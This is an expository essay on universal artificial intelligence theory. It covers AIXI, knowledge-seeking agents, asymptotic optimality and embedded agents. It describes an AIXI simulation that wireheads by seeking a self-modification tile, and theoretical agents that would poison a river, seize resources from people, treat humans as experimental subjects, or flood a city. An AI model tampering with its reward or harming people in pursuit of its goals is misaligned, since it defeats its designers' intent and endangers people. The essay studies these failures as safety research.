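Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, built small simulations that show how far pursuing reward can diverge from seeking truth. In one, a scaled-down AIXI that plans six steps ahead searches a maze for a tile that dispenses reward. As soon as it comes within six steps of a tile that lets it modify itself, it abandons the search and goes straight to that tile. After the modification, every percept carries the maximum reward whatever the agent does, and the agent stops exploring the maze.

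### When AIXI stops looking

AIXI can also stop learning without any such shortcut. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions, which we can picture as levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 1/2. The right lever either never gives a reward or gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the right lever never gives a reward and 1/4 that it does so from the first step, with the remaining 1/4 spread over later steps. The agent discounts rewards by 10% per step.

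On a scale where a steady reward of 1 is worth 1, an unrewarded pull on the right lever loses 0.05, and discovering that the lever gives rewards gains 0.5. A pull is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 1 in 11. At the first step the chance is 1 in 4, so the agent pulls the lever. If the agent pulls it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the lever will ever give a reward has fallen to 1 in 103, and the agent never pulls it again. If the lever then starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent will keep getting 1/2 forever instead of 1.

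AIXI's forecasts for the left lever keep coming true, and giving up on the right lever does maximize its expected reward. But AIXI is optimal only on average over environments, so it can still do badly in this one.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI would eventually perform as well as possible on average over time in every computable environment. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that it can stay suboptimal, and extended the result to every prior that the agent fixes in advance. Unlike the dogmatic prior, this failure doesn't require a specially built reference machine. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, explain that the proof works because AIXI eventually stops exploring. They find this somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents strike a principled balance between exploring and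 using what they know. In Aslanides's version of the theorem, there is an environment in which AIXI's value is exactly 1/2 below the best possible from some step onwards.

### Information in place of reward

If reward makes AIXI stop exploring, one remedy is to replace the reward with another goal. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI" whose only goal is to explore its world. It needs no teacher to give it rewards. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, such agents also avoid the usual conflict between exploring and exploiting because they only explore.

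To turn this into a formula, we need a measure of how much an agent learns. Before it acts, the agent has a weight w(ν) for each hypothesis ν about its environment. For a given action, each hypothesis assigns a probability ν(e) to each possible percept e. The agent's own probability for e, written ξ(e), is the average of these probabilities weighted by w(ν).

The entropy-seeking agent values a percept at minus the logarithm of ξ(e). This is the agent's own log loss, so it seeks out exactly what a predictor tries to avoid. The value it expects from an action is the entropy of the next percept, a measure of how unpredictable the percept is. (Orseau also defined a variant that values a percept at minus its probability, which behaves similarly except with very rare events.)

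The information-gain agent comes from Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*. It values percepts by how much they change its weights. For a single action, the expected information gain is

$$\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\sum_{e}\nu(e)\,\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

By Bayes's rule, the percept e multiplies the weight of ν by ν(e)/ξ(e), so the logarithm is the number of bits by which that weight rises. The inner sum averages this over percepts, using the probabilities ν assigns them, which gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence between ν and the mixture. The outer sum averages over hypotheses. If all the hypotheses with any weight assign the same probabilities to the percepts that could follow an action, the expected gain is zero, even if the percept is unpredictable.

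The two goals are closely related because the entropy of the next percept equals the expected information gain plus the average noise that the hypotheses predict. A deterministic world has no noise, so every surprise rules out at least one hypothesis, and looking for surprises is a good way to learn. In a noisy world, the two agents can behave very differently.

### A screen full of static

In a simple example, an agent is in a room with a drawer and a screen. The drawer contains either a red ball or a blue one, with equal probability. The screen shows a number from 1 to 256 each time the agent looks at it. The numbers are completely random, but the agent gives that hypothesis a probability of only 1/2, and gives the other 1/2 to the hypothesis that the screen always shows 7.

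| Action | Entropy in bits | Expected information gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer for the first time | 1 | 1 |
| Look at the screen for the first time | 4.98 | 0.98 |
| Look again after seeing a number other than 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Open the drawer again | 0 | 0 |

The information-gain agent opens the drawer and looks at the screen. Unless the first number is a 7, it then knows that the numbers are random and gains nothing from looking again. The entropy-seeking agent goes to the screen first, because the first look is worth 4.98 bits and opening the drawer is worth only 1. After that, each look is worth 8 bits, so it keeps watching and never opens the drawer. Aslanides compares this to endless fascination with a detuned television.

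With a universal prior, the information-gain agent's expected gain from watching the static would shrink more slowly. It would never reach zero, because some long program could always turn out to have been generating the static.

M's probabilities can add up to less than one, and this can also lead the entropy-seeking agent to choose an action that teaches it nothing. In an example from Leike and Hutter, one action has a 10% chance of producing a percept that settles which of two hypotheses is true. Another has a 50% chance of producing a percept that both hypotheses predict. With either action, the environment otherwise ends. If the agent doesn't rescale its probabilities to add up to one, the first action scores about 0.43 and the second scores 0.5, so the agent picks the second.

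### What the information-gain agent learns

Orseau and colleagues prove that the information-gain agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, an ability AIXI lacks. The proof of a related theorem in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) shows why seeking information can produce this ability. Any plan's expected information gain is a weighted sum over hypotheses, including the true environment, so the gain is at least the true environment's weight times the divergence between the truth and the agent's predictions for that plan.

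Suppose the true environment has a weight of one in a thousand, and the most informative plan of a given length has an expected gain of less than a millionth of a bit. Then the divergence between the agent's predictions and the true environment's probabilities must be below a thousandth of a bit for every plan of that length. With probability one, the true environment's weight stays above some positive level, so once the best available gain has fallen to zero, the agent can't be badly wrong about the results of any of these plans.

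The gain can fall to zero only if the amount to learn is finite. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* ensures this by using a prior whose weights fall slightly faster with program length than those of the usual universal prior, which keeps its entropy finite.

An agent can accurately predict the results of every available action and still not know which hypothesis is true. No experiment before 2050 can distinguish green emeralds from grue ones, and no experiment can ever distinguish a world with the distant galaxies from one without them. The agent also learns only what its actions would do in its current situation. If it burns a library, it may learn to predict the ashes perfectly without finding out what was in the books.

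Orseau and colleagues also prove that the agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, which would cut it off from everything it could have learned elsewhere. But this protection lasts only while there is something left to learn elsewhere. Suppose a door is equally likely to lead to an empty room or to a pit with no way out. While the agent expects to learn another 100 bits elsewhere, it will put off opening the door, because it would gain one bit and risk losing the chance to learn the other 100. Once it has learned everything else, opening the door still gains one bit and the pit can no longer keep it from learning anything, so it has no reason to avoid opening it.

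The information-gain agent is no harder to approximate than AIXI, at least for a fixed finite lifetime. Leike and Hutter show that for both kinds of knowledge-seeking agent, some limit-computable policy comes within any chosen margin of optimal. Their upper bound for an exactly optimal policy is one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy, and they expect that nobody can improve on it.

### Curiosity in a maze

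The simulations in Aslanides's thesis use mazes on a 10-by-10 grid, where one tile dispenses reward 75% of the time. When Aslanides added a source of noise, both versions of the entropy-seeking agent got "hooked on noise" and didn't explore, while the information-gain agent explored normally.

In another run, the information-gain agent considered for each tile whether it was empty, a wall, a trap or a dispenser. By step 14 it was heading deep into the maze. It first reached the dispenser at step 72 and kept going because several tiles were still unexplored. By step 200 it had long since visited every tile it could reach, but it still had a little to learn, because a dispenser sometimes gives no reward and so one visit can't prove that a tile is empty. After ten visits without a reward, the agent's probability that the tile is empty is 11/12.

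In a noisy maze where the agents knew there was exactly one dispenser, both entropy-seeking agents earned a higher average reward than the scaled-down AIXI, although they weren't trying to earn any. Aslanides had no good explanation for this. The planning method may have played a part, since all these agents choose actions by sampling possible futures instead of calculating the best plan exactly. The agents also consider at most about a hundred simple hypotheses, so the simulations illustrate the theory but hardly test what an agent with a universal prior would do.

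### What curiosity can destroy

The formula for information gain contains only probabilities, whereas AIXI's also includes a reward, which people can at least try to attach to things they care about. A pure information-gain agent will choose an experiment worth 11 bits that poisons a river over a harmless one worth 10 bits. Equipment and energy make more experiments possible, so it also has a reason to take them from whoever is using them. It would keep people around because they are hard to predict, but only as subjects for experiments, and their value to it would fall as it learned to predict them.

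One compromise is an agent that seeks reward but explores more than AIXI does. BayesExp normally acts like AIXI, but it switches to seeking information for a while whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time. Inq, the agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, decides at random whether to explore, and is more likely to do so when it expects to gain more information.

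Researchers judge such agents by two standards. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually does as well as any agent could from its position, in every computable environment. A weakly optimal one does so on average over time, so it can keep making serious mistakes if they become rare enough. Lattimore and Hutter proved that for any computable way of discounting future rewards, no agent that chooses its actions deterministically can meet the strong standard. To meet it, the agent would eventually have to stop making long runs of apparently bad moves, but in some environment one more long run would have led to a much higher reward. Inq avoids this problem by exploring at random. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores only about 14 times in the first million steps but never stops for good. Inq meets the strong standard as long as it doesn't plan further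 and further ahead over time.

Cohen and colleagues prove that meeting the strong standard is dangerous. With probability one, such an agent will either cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated. They compare incapacitation to a mental hospital taking away a patient's pens, because someone with no means of harming themselves has also lost many other abilities.

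The theorem has three conditions:

- The agent must be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including random ones, so it can't rule any of them out in advance.
- The true environment must not offer a way to get nearly the maximum reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption.
- An event counts as accessible only if opportunities for it keep recurring. There must be some computable plan of fixed length that would cause the event with at least some fixed probability, in situations that a program can recognize and that arise infinitely often.

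The proof first shows that the agent has to try everything. Suppose it carries out some plan only ten times, although opportunities keep coming up. Some computable environment matches the real one exactly until the eleventh attempt, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent has seen nothing that rules this environment out and has to perform well there too, so it must try an eleventh time. The same argument applies after any number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving a thousand of them is about 1 in 23,000, and that chance keeps falling because the attempts never end.

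One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. Strong asymptotic optimality would have required him to jump to find out. He didn't think flying was likely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

The theorem applies to events that harm others as well as those that harm the agent. One such event could be the flooding of a city, provided the agent keeps getting opportunities to flood it. A slightly weaker version of the theorem covers weakly optimal agents, including BayesExp. Cohen and colleagues add that the optimal agents they review try everything even when a heaven is available.

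Lattimore and Hutter point out that these agents still count as optimal even after entering an inescapable "hell", because no agent could do better from there. Given that danger, AIXI's decision to stop pulling the lever looks less like a defect. Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable for AIXI to decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

The theorem is about agents that maximize reward, so it doesn't directly cover the pure information-gain agent. That agent has its own reason to avoid traps, but the reason weakens as the agent runs out of other things to learn. Neither kind of agent has any reason to avoid harming other people.

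Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn by doing so. They prove that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. In a simple environment with dangers and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. However, Mentee explores only as its mentor would. If the mentor is a person, that person decides which experiments are worth the risk, and Mentee may stay wrong about the results of experiments that no human would think of trying.

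### An agent inside the world it studies

Like AIXI, all these agents are separate from the world. A real agent's memory and calculations are physical processes, so an experiment could damage them, and a complete account of the world would have to include them.

The most direct repair is to treat the agent's actions as part of the data. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* calls this version joint AIXI. Joint AIXI uses the universal prior to predict a single sequence of alternating actions and percepts. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. The paper considers one of the simplest possible environments, in which each percept repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns this, and the probability it gives to the whole series of correct percepts falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI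 keeps that probability above a fixed positive level because it takes the actions as given and predicts only the percepts.

The problem is that the agent's actions now affect the weights. A program gains weight by predicting what the agent does, even if it is worse at predicting how the world responds. If the actions were computable, some program would predict both correctly and eventually outweigh those that don't. But AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can produce, so no hypothesis can match the true history of the agent and its world.

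The proof assumes an opponent who picks the worst possible actions, which joint AIXI might never choose itself. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one also removes the problem for every deterministic environment, by the same argument that lets M learn to predict selected bits. It is an open question whether rescaling works for random environments, though the paper suggests it probably doesn't. Another option is to let hypotheses predict both actions and percepts but update their weights on the percepts alone. The resulting mixture dominates AIXI's ordinary one, so it can learn the copying environment.

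Reflective oracles are a more thorough fix, because they put the agent and its hypotheses on the same level of computability. An agent that uses such an oracle can have a correct hypothesis about a world that includes the agent. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* describes this as an excellent approach. The main reservation it raises is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the agent would reason about improving itself.

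*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on this approach. The agent's hypotheses are whole universes, each containing the agent itself, its surroundings and any other agents. It predicts its own future actions along with its percepts. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge on what actually happens. With reflective oracles, several such agents can predict one another correctly, even though each one's behaviour depends on what it expects the others to do.

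The preference for short programs then affects what the agent believes about other agents. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, adding an exact copy of it to the universe might take only 20 more, while adding an unrelated agent would take another 1,000. The universe with the copy therefore starts with 2<sup>980</sup> times the weight of the other. As a result, the agent treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Against an exact copy, the agent cooperates because it expects the copy to do the same.

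An experiment shows what an action causes only if the choice of action isn't itself a sign of something else. So an agent that tries to learn about the world while treating its own actions as evidence may misread its own history, like the doctor who couldn't tell whether the drug was responsible.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that its embedded agents settle into a state where each one's behaviour is close to the best response to its beliefs. Those beliefs become accurate about what the agents do and see. But like AIXI, these agents try to maximize reward, so they can still be wrong about actions that nobody takes.
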